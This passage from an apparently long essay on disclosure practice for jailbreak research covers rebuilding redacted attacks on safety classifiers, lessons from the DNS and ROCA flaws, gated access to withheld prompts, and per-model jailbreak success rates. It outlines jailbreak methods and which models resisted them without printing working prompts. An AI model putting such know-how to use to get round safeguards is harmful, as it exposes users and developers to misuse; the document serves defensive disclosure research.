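In May 2026, Anthropic researchers used the same attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models perform while jailbroken. According to the paper's credits, Zihan Wang implemented the attack and ran it against the company's deployed safeguards. Davies and colleagues had already thanked a Zihan Wang, almost certainly the same person, for replicating their work and exploring defences. The researchers therefore probably did not build the attack from the public paper alone, which would have been evidence that the redactions had failed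 within about three months.

Anthropic built its own version but had a connection to the original team. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether AISI supplied any code, but they credit their partnerships with the British and American AI institutes for access to strong jailbreaks. Wang may also be the company researcher who needed several weeks, but UK AISI names neither the researcher nor the company, and OpenAI replicated the attack too.

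The study is therefore a second measurement of the attack rather than a test of the redactions. One run of the search produced 135 attack strings. These strings got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the latest classifier, depending on which of three protected models Zhu and colleagues used. They reduced the models' performance on harmless biology questions by less than 5%, whereas many other jailbreaks made the models noticeably worse at answering. The withheld material would be valuable to an attacker, so these results support the decision to withhold it.

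Zhu and colleagues redacted less in their test of 28 jailbreaks. They left out the full templates "to avoid enabling misuse" but briefly described each jailbreak. A short description is enough to rebuild at least the encoding when a jailbreak simply puts the request in a well-known code such as Morse, but it reveals only the theme when a jailbreak wraps the request in a long, carefully written scenario.

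### Why one rebuild took minutes and another took weeks

The times of half an hour and several weeks don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two projects differed in several ways. Fang and colleagues gave their agents complete papers, often with the exact wording of the attack. Davies and colleagues had left out the details that make their search efficient.

The attacks also differ in how quickly a programmer can find a mistake. Most of the 30 attacks produce a result after one or a few messages, so an agent can find and fix a mistake within minutes. With AISI's attack, a programmer might send hundreds of thousands of queries before learning that the search could not succeed, and might still not know whether the fault lies in the program, the settings or the target's defences.

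The standard of success also differed. Fang and colleagues needed to come close to a published figure, usually on a version of GPT-4, while AISI's attack has to get past much stronger defences. One of its two commercial targets, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, had failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human attempts to break it.

Someone could measure the effect of redaction alone by taking the papers that Fang and colleagues used, removing the templates, then the settings, then whole steps, and running the same agents after each cut. This would show which omissions slow down someone trying to rebuild an attack. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests only that missing code is a weak barrier for short, text-based attacks, while missing details may be a strong barrier for attacks that are slow and expensive to test.

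Either barrier may weaken over time. Fang and colleagues ran their agents on models from late 2025, and better coding agents will need less detail to fill the gaps. An author who estimates that a rebuild would take weeks should date the estimate and name the tools the testers used.

### Marking what is missing

One researcher's 2026 post on a universal jailbreak shows a different way to redact. The researcher was building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and used a program with a long prompt to generate realistic examples of this behaviour. The researcher planned to publish the prompt with the rest of the code, but a few hours of changes turned it into a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. An ordinary open-source release would therefore have included the core of the attack, even though the project had nothing to do with jailbreaks.

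The post lists the general families of technique that the jailbreak combines, all described in earlier papers, and gives success rates on 179 harmful requests for 23 models. It omits the prompt and how the techniques fit together. The researcher marked each omission with "REDACTED" and a short note on what belonged there. AI safety institutes and affected companies can ask for the full version.

These labels are better than silent omission because readers know what they have not seen and can tell a deliberate gap in the argument from an unexplained one. Davies and colleagues list their omissions by category, which tells readers less about where those omissions affect the method.

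The post also reports tests of the jailbreak's six components, which it identifies only by number. The researcher removed one component at a time and measured how far the success rate fell. Removing component 1 cut the rate by 98 points on one model and 49 on another, while removing component 6 made no real difference on any model. Each of the other components mattered for at least one model.

From this, readers can learn that the jailbreak depends on different parts in different models, so a company that blocks one part may leave other models open. They can also see that the researcher's intuition was unreliable, since component 6 mattered less than expected. But they can't tell what to block, or match the six numbered components to the four families of technique that the post names. They also can't check the researcher's concern that removing a component may have an effect partly because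 it shortens the prompt.

Test results for unnamed components therefore reveal little to attackers or defenders. The researcher's advice to developers reveals more, because it singles out one family of techniques for extra testing and so hints at what was withheld. Researchers who redact a results section should check their recommendations just as carefully.

Withholding the prompt protects some models more than others. The researcher argues that every technique in it was already public, and Timm and colleagues showed that a capable attacker can cheaply find another universal jailbreak for some models. The newest Anthropic models tested resisted the prompt completely, so publishing it would not have put them at risk. The prompt is probably most useful to attackers in biology, where Timm and colleagues' random search found no universal jailbreak. An outside biologist reviewed some of the answers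 the prompt drew from Google's and xAI's models and found extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics, along with errors and gaps.

### The 2008 DNS flaw

Computer security researchers have been redacting for much longer, and two well-known cases show how withheld details can become public. The first involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address of the machine that hosts it. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to plant false addresses in it, which would let an attacker send people to a fake bank or intercept their email. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky and the main software makers worked on a fix in secret and designed it to hide the exact nature of the flaw. They released it on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for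 30 days and planned to reveal the details at a conference on 6 August.

The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess at the flaw after reading an introductory text on DNS for a few minutes every other evening. His post, *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), also argues against the request for silence. Suppose someone with some security background needs $N$ days to work out the flaw, and a clever criminal with money at stake needs $N/4$. Silence protects people for the full 30 days only if $N/4 > 30$. If $N$ is 4, criminals have the answer after a day and everyone else has "a false perception of having time". If nobody speculates in public, nobody finds out what $N$ is.

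Flake is often credited with working out the flaw, but sources disagree on whether he had all of it. On the day he published his ideas, the security company Matasano posted a full explanation on its website and quickly withdrew it, but copies had already spread. A surviving copy, *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008), states that Flake had "figured out the flaw". A mailing-list message of the same day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), instead calls his ideas "close, but incomplete" and credits Matasano with the missing details, which it knew because Kaminsky had briefed one of its researchers. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) also reports that someone who already had the details confirmed Flake's speculation. An outsider thus worked out most of the flaw in about two weeks, and an insider then supplied the rest or at least confirmed it.

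The secrecy had led to the briefing. Administrators wanted to know why they should install a patch that caused trouble with some firewalls, and several security experts, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano, suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating. Kaminsky convinced Ptacek and another sceptic by explaining the flaw to them in a private call, and the leak came from Matasano two weeks later.

Working attacks followed within days. H.D. Moore, creator of the attack toolkit Metasploit, told SC Magazine (*Exploit code released for DNS vulnerability*) that the code was easy to build from Kaminsky's interview with Wired. Moore's co-author, writing for Rapid7 (2008), had been willing to wait for the conference but knew of several other attacks in development before, during and after their own work. Soon afterwards, attackers used the flaw to show a false Google page to people whose requests went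 through some of AT&T's servers.

By the time of the conference, 70% of Fortune 500 companies had installed the fix, but 30% to 40% of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable. Two weeks of secrecy probably helped some of those companies, but neither two weeks nor the planned 30 days would have been enough for everyone.

### The 2017 ROCA flaw

Outsiders did more of the work in the case of ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips produced keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the owner's messages or forge a signature. According to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the researchers found the flaw in January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February, announced it on 16 October and published the full method on 30 October. With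 the announcement they released a tool for checking whether a key was affected.

Two other cryptographers decided not to wait for the paper. In Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, they describe how they read the tool's source code and saw that it divided $N$ by small primes and looked at the remainders. A normal key can leave any remainder from 1 to 36 when divided by 37, but an Infineon key leaves only 1, 10 or 26. Those are exactly the powers of 10 in this arithmetic:

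$$10^1 \equiv 10,\qquad 10^2 \equiv 26,\qquad 10^3 \equiv 1 \pmod{37}$$

The simplest explanation was that the chip built each secret prime from powers of some fixed number. This fitted the paper's announced title, which mentioned Coppersmith's attack, a known family of methods for finding a prime factor from partial information about it. Bernstein and Lange had the main ideas within a day and a working attack within a week, without working on it full time.

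They published a hash of their results at each stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which anyone who later sees the file can use to check that it has not changed. In a message, Bernstein (2017) dated the working attack to 21 October, nine days before the full paper came out. Their next version was 5% to 25% faster than the speed the discoverers had announced.

The rebuild was quick partly because Nemec and colleagues had released so much. Bernstein and Lange stress that their work was not independent, and describe the released information as "in fact the critical information in the paper". Nemec and colleagues also answered their emails, confirming that the guess about the primes was correct and that the first attack worked on real keys, and pointing out an earlier observation that helped speed up the next version. Some of the same researchers had reported in 2016 that Infineon's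 keys were visibly non-random, so clues were available even without the tool.

Nemec and colleagues could hardly have withheld their detection tool, because owners of affected chips needed it to check whether to replace their keys. But any tool that recognises a weakness contains a description of it. The same problem arises if a team withholds its jailbreak prompts but publishes a filter that detects them, because readers can study what the filter detects.

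The case also shows that published costs soon go out of date. Bernstein and Lange were alarmed by a statement that large-scale fraud with Estonian identity cards, which voters used in online elections, was inconceivable because of the cost. The statement appeared to rest on an estimate of €80,000 per card, and they put the real cost thousands of times lower. AISI's $330 for defeating Anthropic's classifiers is likewise what one team paid for one version of its search.

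### Comparing these cases with jailbreaks

Flake, Bernstein and Lange knew that a flaw existed and roughly where to look, and they had been told that the attack worked. This greatly narrowed their search because they didn't have to wonder whether it was worth pursuing. A redacted jailbreak paper has the same effect, because readers can learn from its title and attack success rate that a technique works and on which models, even if everything else is missing.

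The security researchers could also test their guesses easily and in private. Bernstein and Lange tried theirs on public keys they had downloaded, and anyone could set up a name server to test a DNS attack. Someone trying to reconstruct a hand-written jailbreak is in much the same position, especially with an open-weight model, because one message is enough to see whether an idea works. Redacting such a jailbreak will probably delay people by days or weeks at most. The redactions in AISI's attack should last longer, because anyone guessing at the missing parts has to send a huge number of suspicious requests to a company that can ban the account.

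The DNS and ROCA flaws also differed in that people could mostly fix them by installing an update or replacing keys, and a short period of secrecy gave them time to do so. Davies and colleagues do not expect companies to be able to patch their attack in the same way, so their redactions have to last until the companies have better monitoring, and redaction only delays the harm if nobody is working on a fix.

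### Testing a redaction before publication

Before publishing, authors can test how much protection their omissions give by asking a capable engineer who has not seen the attack to rebuild it from the public material. The engineer should have a current coding agent and a limit on time and money. The material should include everything a stranger could find: the title, the appendices, the recommendations, any detection tool, the team's earlier papers and the slides for the talk. The ROCA rebuild started from a tool and a title, and Moore's DNS attack started from an interview, so testing only the paper would miss leaks like these.

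The test should use the paper's original target or a close substitute and record the rebuilder's best success rate. For a short text-based attack, Fang and colleagues' results suggest an agent may need only about half an hour, so skipping the test is hard to justify. For an attack like AISI's, a failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a determined attacker may have much more time than the testers.

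If the testers rebuild the attack easily, the omissions mostly hinder people who want to check the result. The authors can either publish the code and settings or remove more of the method, depending on how much harm a working copy could do. If the testers fail, the authors can add back one detail at a time, starting with those that checkers need most, and stop before the attack works.

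## Sharing withheld material on request

A team's redactions, if they work, prevent readers from rebuilding the attack and so from checking it. Gated access partly solves this, but attackers and researchers want the same prompts, so it works only as well as the team can judge who is asking.

Researchers have restricted access to different kinds of material, and their terms vary widely in strictness. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used a model trained for attacks to target three commercial chatbots and withheld the prompts that worked. Yu and colleagues withheld the best templates their program generated. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, compiled 1,554 requests for malicious code from four public collections. These are harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, but the access terms are unusually detailed. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple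 Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, got image generators to draw forbidden pictures and withheld most of the pictures. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, catalogued 41 recurring weaknesses in AI systems and withheld the full test transcripts. The table lists their terms from loosest to strictest.

| Source | Gated material | Who decides | What an applicant must show | What a recipient promises |
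|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Working prompts, and summaries of two harmful requests | The author | A wish to replicate the study; for the summaries, being a "verified" safety researcher | Nothing stated |
| Yu and colleagues | Generated templates | The authors | A verified educational email address | Research use |
| Young and Moody | Text of the 1,554 requests | The authors | Being a "bona fide" researcher in defensive work | To keep to a list of permitted uses |
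| Mukhopadhyay | Most of the generated images | Not stated | Being a "vetted" safety researcher | The terms of an unpublished data use agreement |
| Schwarz | Full transcripts | The author | Being a peer reviewer, an editor or an affected developer | Confidentiality for reviewers; no redistribution |

### An email to the author

Owiredu-Ashley does not explain how to become a "verified" researcher or how long a request takes to answer. This kind of gate stops people who would use a prompt they came across but wouldn't write to a stranger for one. Anyone who can write a plausible request can still get through, because the author has no stated way of checking it.

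The study consisted of 15 conversations, one for each pairing of five harmful requests with three models, and four ended in a jailbreak. With a single attempt per pairing, luck could account for much of the 26.7% success rate. The four successful conversations used only five prompts in total, so a reader who had those prompts could repeat each conversation a hundred times to check.

An attacker needs the withheld material less because Owiredu-Ashley also describes the attacking model as part of the release. As with the public code of *Papillon*, the gate mainly stops people who cannot run the program, which took four high-end graphics processors in the study.

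Conversation logs can also expose withheld prompts. The study's software writes the attacker's prompt into every log entry, and the paper lists conversation logs among the released files. An author who publishes logs but gates prompts has to strip the prompts from every file and should check that the models' replies do not quote them.

### A university address

Yu and colleagues replaced the author's judgement with a simple rule that applicants must have a verified educational email address. This proves that an applicant has access to a university email account, but doesn't show why they want the templates. A student who plans to misuse them, or someone using a stolen account, passes as easily as a professor.

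Read literally, the rule also excludes people with good reasons to ask, such as staff at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, who do some of the most thorough testing. An email address is also only a loose guide to a person's work, as the authors in the table show. Owiredu-Ashley is an independent researcher with a university address and would pass. Mukhopadhyay belongs to an Indian technical institute but gives a Gmail address, and would need a different one to pass. Schwarz is independent and uses an address from the ACM, a society for computing professionals, which probably would not count.

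The gated templates were valuable in 2023 because finding templates that worked across several models took 80,000 queries, and the best five together got forbidden answers to more than 90% of the test questions from ChatGPT, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Since the code was public, the gate mainly made outsiders repeat that search. But the paper's appendix prints one reusable template that worked on Bard, Claude 2, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which undid much of the gate's potential benefit.

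### A gated dataset with written terms

Young and Moody chose Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, where dataset owners can require people to apply before downloading. They offer access for measuring how often models refuse, safety training, studying what happens inside a model when it refuses, and related defensive work. Recipients may not train models to write more malicious code, attack computer systems or evade the safety filters of deployed products. Read strictly, the last ban would stop a recipient from using the requests to test jailbreaks on a commercial chatbot, which many jailbreak researchers would want to do. Young and Moody ask anyone in doubt to write to them first.

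The most precise terms protect the people who wrote the original prompts. The maintainers of the four source collections get 14 days to review the release before anyone can download it. If a prompt's author later asks for its removal, Young and Moody promise to reply within five business days and to remove the text within 30, keeping only the labels and identifiers. They set no deadline for answering people who apply for access. When the paper appeared in May 2026, no one could get access yet, because it was to open only after peer review.

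This gate does little to prevent misuse, since every prompt was already public. Young and Moody also publish their labels and filtering code, and note that other researchers can use the labels to rebuild a companion set of 388 prompts from its public source. The gate was probably more useful for avoiding legal problems, because two of the four source collections came without a licence. A team with more dangerous material could still borrow the structure: a list of permitted uses, a list of banned ones, a contact address for doubtful cases and self-imposed deadlines.

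### A data use agreement

A data use agreement is a contract that limits what the recipient may do with the data and whom they may show it to. Mukhopadhyay promises to share the full dataset under such an agreement but publishes neither the agreement nor the vetting procedure, so readers cannot tell whether they would qualify.

Signing puts a requester's name on record and creates some legal risk if they lie or leak the material. This probably deters people who could lose a job or career. It does much less to deter someone who signs with a false name, and a lone academic is unlikely to sue a stranger in another country.

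Mukhopadhyay gated the outputs and released all the jailbreak prompts, the reverse of what the other jailbreak studies did. There is a case for gating images, because a forged newspaper page or a sexual picture does its harm when people see it. But anyone with the prompts can still make such pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, the open-weight image generator in the study, so the gate limits the spread of these particular images but not the attack.

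The gate makes the results harder to check. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 83%, 67% and 100% for the three image generators, while the full results give 69%, 56% and 88% even with the largest number of attempts. A reader with the study's images, of which there are about 3,200, could score them again and see which set of figures is more accurate, but would first have to get access, and the terms for access are not published.

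### A restricted archive

Schwarz does not invite the public to apply for the full transcripts. Reviewers and editors can see them under their journal's confidentiality rules, and affected developers can have them to reproduce and fix the problems. Everyone else gets cleaned-up prompts, the scoring rules and summary figures. Where a model produced something close to working attack code, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and system calls with placeholders but kept the steps in order.

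False credentials hardly matter here, because an editor or a company's security team is easy to identify. But the people who can see the evidence are unlikely to discuss it publicly. Reviewers usually work anonymously and before publication, and a developer has little reason to announce that an attack on its own product works as described. Schwarz offers both groups a commitment, a short code that would show whether the archive had changed, but this doesn't help an outsider who doubts the results two years later and has no stated way to apply for access.

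Letting AI safety institutes apply too would fix much of this, and the researcher behind the "REDACTED" labels does so. The institutes have the skill to rerun an attack, and they publish some of their findings.

### Copies

No gate can recall a file after someone has downloaded it. Suppose that each recipient has the same small probability $p$ of leaking the material, independently of the others. The chance that it is still private after $n$ people have received it is

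$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, an illustrative figure, the material has about a 61% chance of staying private among 50 recipients and a 13% chance among 200. Material available to anyone with a university address will therefore probably leak eventually, even if nearly every recipient is honest. An archive shared with only five people may well stay private, but small groups can leak too, as happened when the DNS flaw got out through Matasano.

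Takedown terms cover only the hosted copy. Authors who want to trace a leak can add a different harmless decoy prompt to each copy they send. They cannot mark the real prompts by rewording them, because recipients need the exact text to check the reported result. A decoy would identify a recipient who posted the whole file, but not one who passed on a single prompt.

### How often authors keep the promise

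Several teams have measured how often authors share ordinary research data they describe as "available on request", but none of them measured this for jailbreak research.

Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, asked for data from 310 papers in *Nature* and *Science*. They received it in 39.4% of cases, were refused in 19.4%, and got no reply in 41.3% despite two reminders. The median wait for data was 15 days. Promising to share data on request seems to have made almost no difference. Authors who had promised did so 42.3% of the time and those who hadn't did so 38.3% of the time, a gap that chance could easily explain. Tedersoo and colleagues want journals to stop accepting such promises.

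Requests to authors in less prominent journals have succeeded less often. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, contacted authors who had declared in BioMed Central journals that they would share their data. These authors ignored 86% of the requests, according to *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023). For *Data sharing statements* (2025), a team emailed 419 authors of clinical papers who had made the same offer, though 14 of the addresses no longer worked. Of the 137 who replied, 43 were able or willing to share, 49 would share under certain conditions and 26 refused.

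Requests for data go unanswered much more often than they are refused. *Expanding the data Ark* (2024), a project to open up the data behind highly cited social science papers, could not obtain 117 datasets. In 93 of those cases nobody answered, in 21 the authors refused, and in the other three they said they were finding or preparing the data but never sent it. A requester who gets no reply has few other options. In metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, researchers describe waiting almost six months for the data behind a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*. When they complained, the journal replied that it encourages sharing but does not require it.

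It is hard to say whether jailbreak authors would do better. The reasons Tedersoo and colleagues heard most often for refusing to share data were a lack of time to look for it (29.2%) and its loss (27.7%). Both should be less common for a set of prompts, which is a small text file that takes a minute to attach. But a jailbreak author who sends prompts to the wrong person might help a criminal, while an ecologist sharing measurements risks little. For an author who can't tell whether a requester is legitimate, ignoring the email is easy and seems safe.

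Tedersoo and colleagues estimated that the availability of data on request falls by 5.9% a year, which would cut it by nearly half in ten years. Students and independent researchers write many jailbreak papers, and they become harder to reach when they change addresses or leave the field.

*Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* is mildly encouraging for independent researchers who request material. It found that 54% of scientists replied to requests from Gmail accounts, a higher rate than in some earlier studies that used institutional addresses, and concluded that the drawback of using Gmail was small. The comparison is rough because the studies drew on different journals. The result may also not carry over to jailbreaks, where the address is often the only evidence the author has about the sender.

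### Selling access

A company can pay staff to manage access to withheld material by charging for that access. 0DIN collects reports of jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI models and publishes some of them. On 24 August 2026, its *Public Disclosures* had 92 visible reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. A public entry describes the technique in a sentence or so and gives a severity rating and a score, but leaves out the prompt. Customers get what 0DIN advertises as "hundreds of days of early access" to the rest, including the reports that developers are using to patch their systems.

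Charging for access does not vet buyers. A price keeps out casual readers and people who cannot afford it, but a fraud gang may be willing and able to pay. The disclosure page offers to "unlock" the hidden reports without naming any condition on who may buy. The risk is greater because 0DIN sells access while developers are still working on their patches. The arrangement also gives the seller a reason to keep reports hidden for longer than safety requires.

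Selling access still has advantages. A business has a reason to answer its customers that an unpaid author lacks, and payment usually leaves a record of who the customer was. A bank that runs a chatbot has a real use for early warning. The objection would be much weaker if 0DIN stated next to the offer which buyers it turns away and what customers promise. Price would still be a barrier for students and independent researchers, who might want to check the reports.

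### Terms to state in the paper

Most of the failures above happen because the authors left something unsaid. A workable gate needs at least the following terms, and they should appear in the paper, where reviewers can object to them.

- The authors should say who is eligible and what proves it. "Bona fide" and "vetted" are no use to an applicant. A named project, some earlier work and a referee whom the authors can contact would let an independent researcher qualify without a university address.
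- They should say how long a decision takes. Fifteen working days is realistic, given how quickly the willing authors sent data to Tedersoo and colleagues. A refusal should come with a reason, and someone other than the author should be able to review it.
- They should list the permitted uses, including whether recipients may test the material on live commercial services and publish the success rates they find. A recipient who may not report a failed replication is of little use to other readers.
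- They should name a successor, preferably an institution with a shared mailbox, who holds a copy and takes over if the author leaves or stops answering.
- They should set an end date. For a commercial service, this could be the day the developer retires the last affected model, after which the authors either publish the material or explain why they will not. For an open-weight model, the authors need a fixed date on which to review the decision. Without one, the gate closes for good when somebody stops reading their email.

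## Demonstrating attacks on retired, patched or open-weight models

A team can avoid deciding who may see its prompts by publishing them to everyone but showing them working only on a target that seems harmless. Researchers use four kinds of target, which are easy to confuse because a paper may call any of them an old or test model.

| Target | What an attacker gains from a published prompt | Who can repeat the test |
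|---|---|---|
| Retired model: the developer has switched it off | Nothing from that model, but perhaps a working prompt for its successors or rivals | Only the developer, if it kept a copy |
| Patched model: still in service, but the developer has blocked the attack | A prompt that fails as written and may work again after small changes | Outsiders can confirm that the prompt fails now, but not that it ever worked |
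| Open-weight stand-in: a downloadable model that the team attacks in place of a commercial one | A working prompt for every downloaded copy, and perhaps for commercial models | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Weak test system: a target that the team sets up to be easy to beat | The idea behind the attack | Anyone, as long as every part of the system stays available |

Demonstrating an attack on a weak test system helps attackers the least. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it published a string that beats only its simple test classifier. But that classifier is an OpenAI model with special instructions, so if the model is available only through OpenAI's service, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment after OpenAI retires the model.

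Findings about patched models are hard to check for a different reason. Someone who tries a jailbreak prompt after a patch cannot tell whether the earlier finding was right. The researcher who marked omissions with "REDACTED" in a 2026 post had found xAI's Grok 4 one of the easiest models to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025. In later tests, the same prompt worked on only 11.2% of requests. xAI may have blocked this particular jailbreak or simply added safeguards, but has confirmed neither.

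### Whether old attacks work on new models

Anyone can paste a published prompt into a current chatbot and see within a minute whether it works. Naming only an old model in the paper therefore helps only if readers don't bother to try the prompt on newer ones. The main protection comes from the prompt failing on the models people use now, and authors often assume that it will fail.

The broadest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who ran their 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models. The average attack success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Newer models are harder to break on average. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and also found lower success rates on newer releases, most clearly within a single model family.

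The averages hide large differences between attacks. Six of the 30 never worked on GPT-5.1, while one worked 94% of the time and another 90%. Half never worked on gpt-oss-120b, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. An attack's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. Twenty-seven of the 30 attacks come from papers dated before November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and one from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time. An author who had published that attack in 2024 because they expected the next generation to resist it would have been wrong.

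Fang and colleagues tested methods, using each program to produce new prompts. The researcher with the "REDACTED" labels tested something closer to what a reader of a paper could do, sending one fixed, unreleased prompt template to 23 models. The researcher wrote the template in September 2025, before many of the models came out. The table gives the share of 179 harmful requests for which the automated judge gave the answer full marks, with and without the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering.

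| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
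| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |

The assumption held completely for Anthropic's models, partly for Google's and not at all for DeepSeek's. Suppose the researcher had waited until Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, then published the prompt with results for that model alone. This would have looked cautious and left Anthropic's newer models safe, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would have answered nearly every request made with the prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a third of them. Testing the prompt only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors would not have revealed this.

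Even within one company, a newer model isn't always more resistant. The prompt worked on 83.8% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google launched in preview in March 2026, compared with 56.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched the previous November.

These figures call for caution. Each comes from a single run with an automated judge, and the researcher found that roughly 1% of the successes were doubtful. A low score can also reflect a filter around the model rather than the model's own training. More importantly, the researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025, so some of the later models may resist this prompt because their developers had seen it. A prompt that no developer has seen might keep working for longer.

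A prompt that fails on every current model may need only small changes to work again, like the template that Yu and colleagues revived on an updated ChatGPT. Before publishing an old prompt, authors should therefore test it, and a few obvious variations, on current models from several developers. They should report that they ran these tests and when, but they need not say which models were vulnerable, because that would help attackers choose targets.

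### What an old or weak target shows

Showing an attack only on an old model also weakens the evidence that the attack works well. None of the 30 attacks scored below 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and several reached 100%. A paper that reports 90% on that model has shown that its attack does a bit better than average on a model that almost any attack can break. Readers can't tell from that result whether the attack would work on a current model. EquaCode, one of the attacks Fang and colleagues rebuilt, scored 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% on gpt-oss-120b.

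Testing on an open-weight substitute can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is on the target model. The attack that did best on GPT-5.1, with a 94% success rate, never worked on gpt-oss-120b, even though OpenAI made both models. It worked every time on the open-weight Qwen3-14B. Attacks that rewrite a request as code or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. A team that screened its attacks on gpt-oss-120b would have dismissed some of the ones OpenAI most needed to know about.

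A small model chosen as an easy target can also turn out to be harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* includes cases where attacks succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow complicated, multi-step jailbreak instructions and gave muddled answers. A low attack success rate on such a model reflects its limited ability more than its safeguards.

Attack demonstrations on old models tend to have less scientific value the safer they are to publish. A prompt that fails on all current models is fairly safe to publish and still has some use as a record of how a safeguard failed or as material for testing judges, but it provides little information about present risks. If the prompt does work on current models, the result matters much more, and showing it only on an old model hides its importance from careful readers without stopping attackers.

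### When the developer switches the model off

The researcher's prompt got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer all 179 requests without reasoning, but Anthropic retired the model before the researcher had tested it with reasoning enabled. The missing test could have mattered a lot, because reasoning sharply reduced the prompt's success on Kimi K2.5 but slightly raised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody outside Anthropic can now run that test.

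According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the retirement on 28 October 2025 and carried it out on 19 February 2026, almost four months later. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and requests to a retired model fail. Other platforms that sell access to Claude, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates, so a model sometimes remains available there longer. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies as one of the drawbacks of its policy.

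OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity with the sales team, but this is unlikely to help a student who wants to repeat a few hundred queries.

Google's practice is the most likely to produce a wrong result without anybody noticing. When it shuts down a model on its Gemini service for developers, it often sends requests for the old name to a newer model. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026, shut it down eleven days later, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who reran the unreleased prompt under the old name after the shutdown would expect about 56% and get something like 34%, and might conclude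 that the researcher had exaggerated. Since October, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's separate cloud platform typically returns an error for a retired model, so users can at least tell that the model is gone.

Even if a developer has announced no plan to retire a model, authors can't rely on it staying available. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and said they were not deprecated. By 2 November it had deprecated two of them. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro began going to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December.

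Model retirements already have a large effect on published research. Six of the ten models that Fang and colleagues tested run only on company services. Anthropic had retired both Claude models from its own platforms before July 2026, the date on the current version of the paper. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to be retired on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April, which will leave only the four open-weight models. Even the results for those four will become harder to check in January, because GPT-4o also scored every answer.

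The poetry study also tested models that have been or soon will be withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August and plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to another model, and GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December. If Bisconti and colleagues released their 20 poems next year, readers could repeat the test on DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, but not on those four models.

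Withheld prompts released after the developer has retired the last affected model can do little harm on that model, but readers can no longer use them to check the result. Outsiders can repeat a test only while the model is running, so authors should look up its retirement date before they agree to a long delay or a slow journal review. A preview model is a particularly bad choice for a paper's main result because it may be retired soon.

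#### Access after retirement

Developers could solve much of this by keeping retired models available to researchers. Anthropic retires models because the cost and difficulty of serving them rise roughly in line with their number, but in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* it promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. So Anthropic could still finish the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test or let someone else do so, though if it ran the test itself, it would be checking a claim about its own product.

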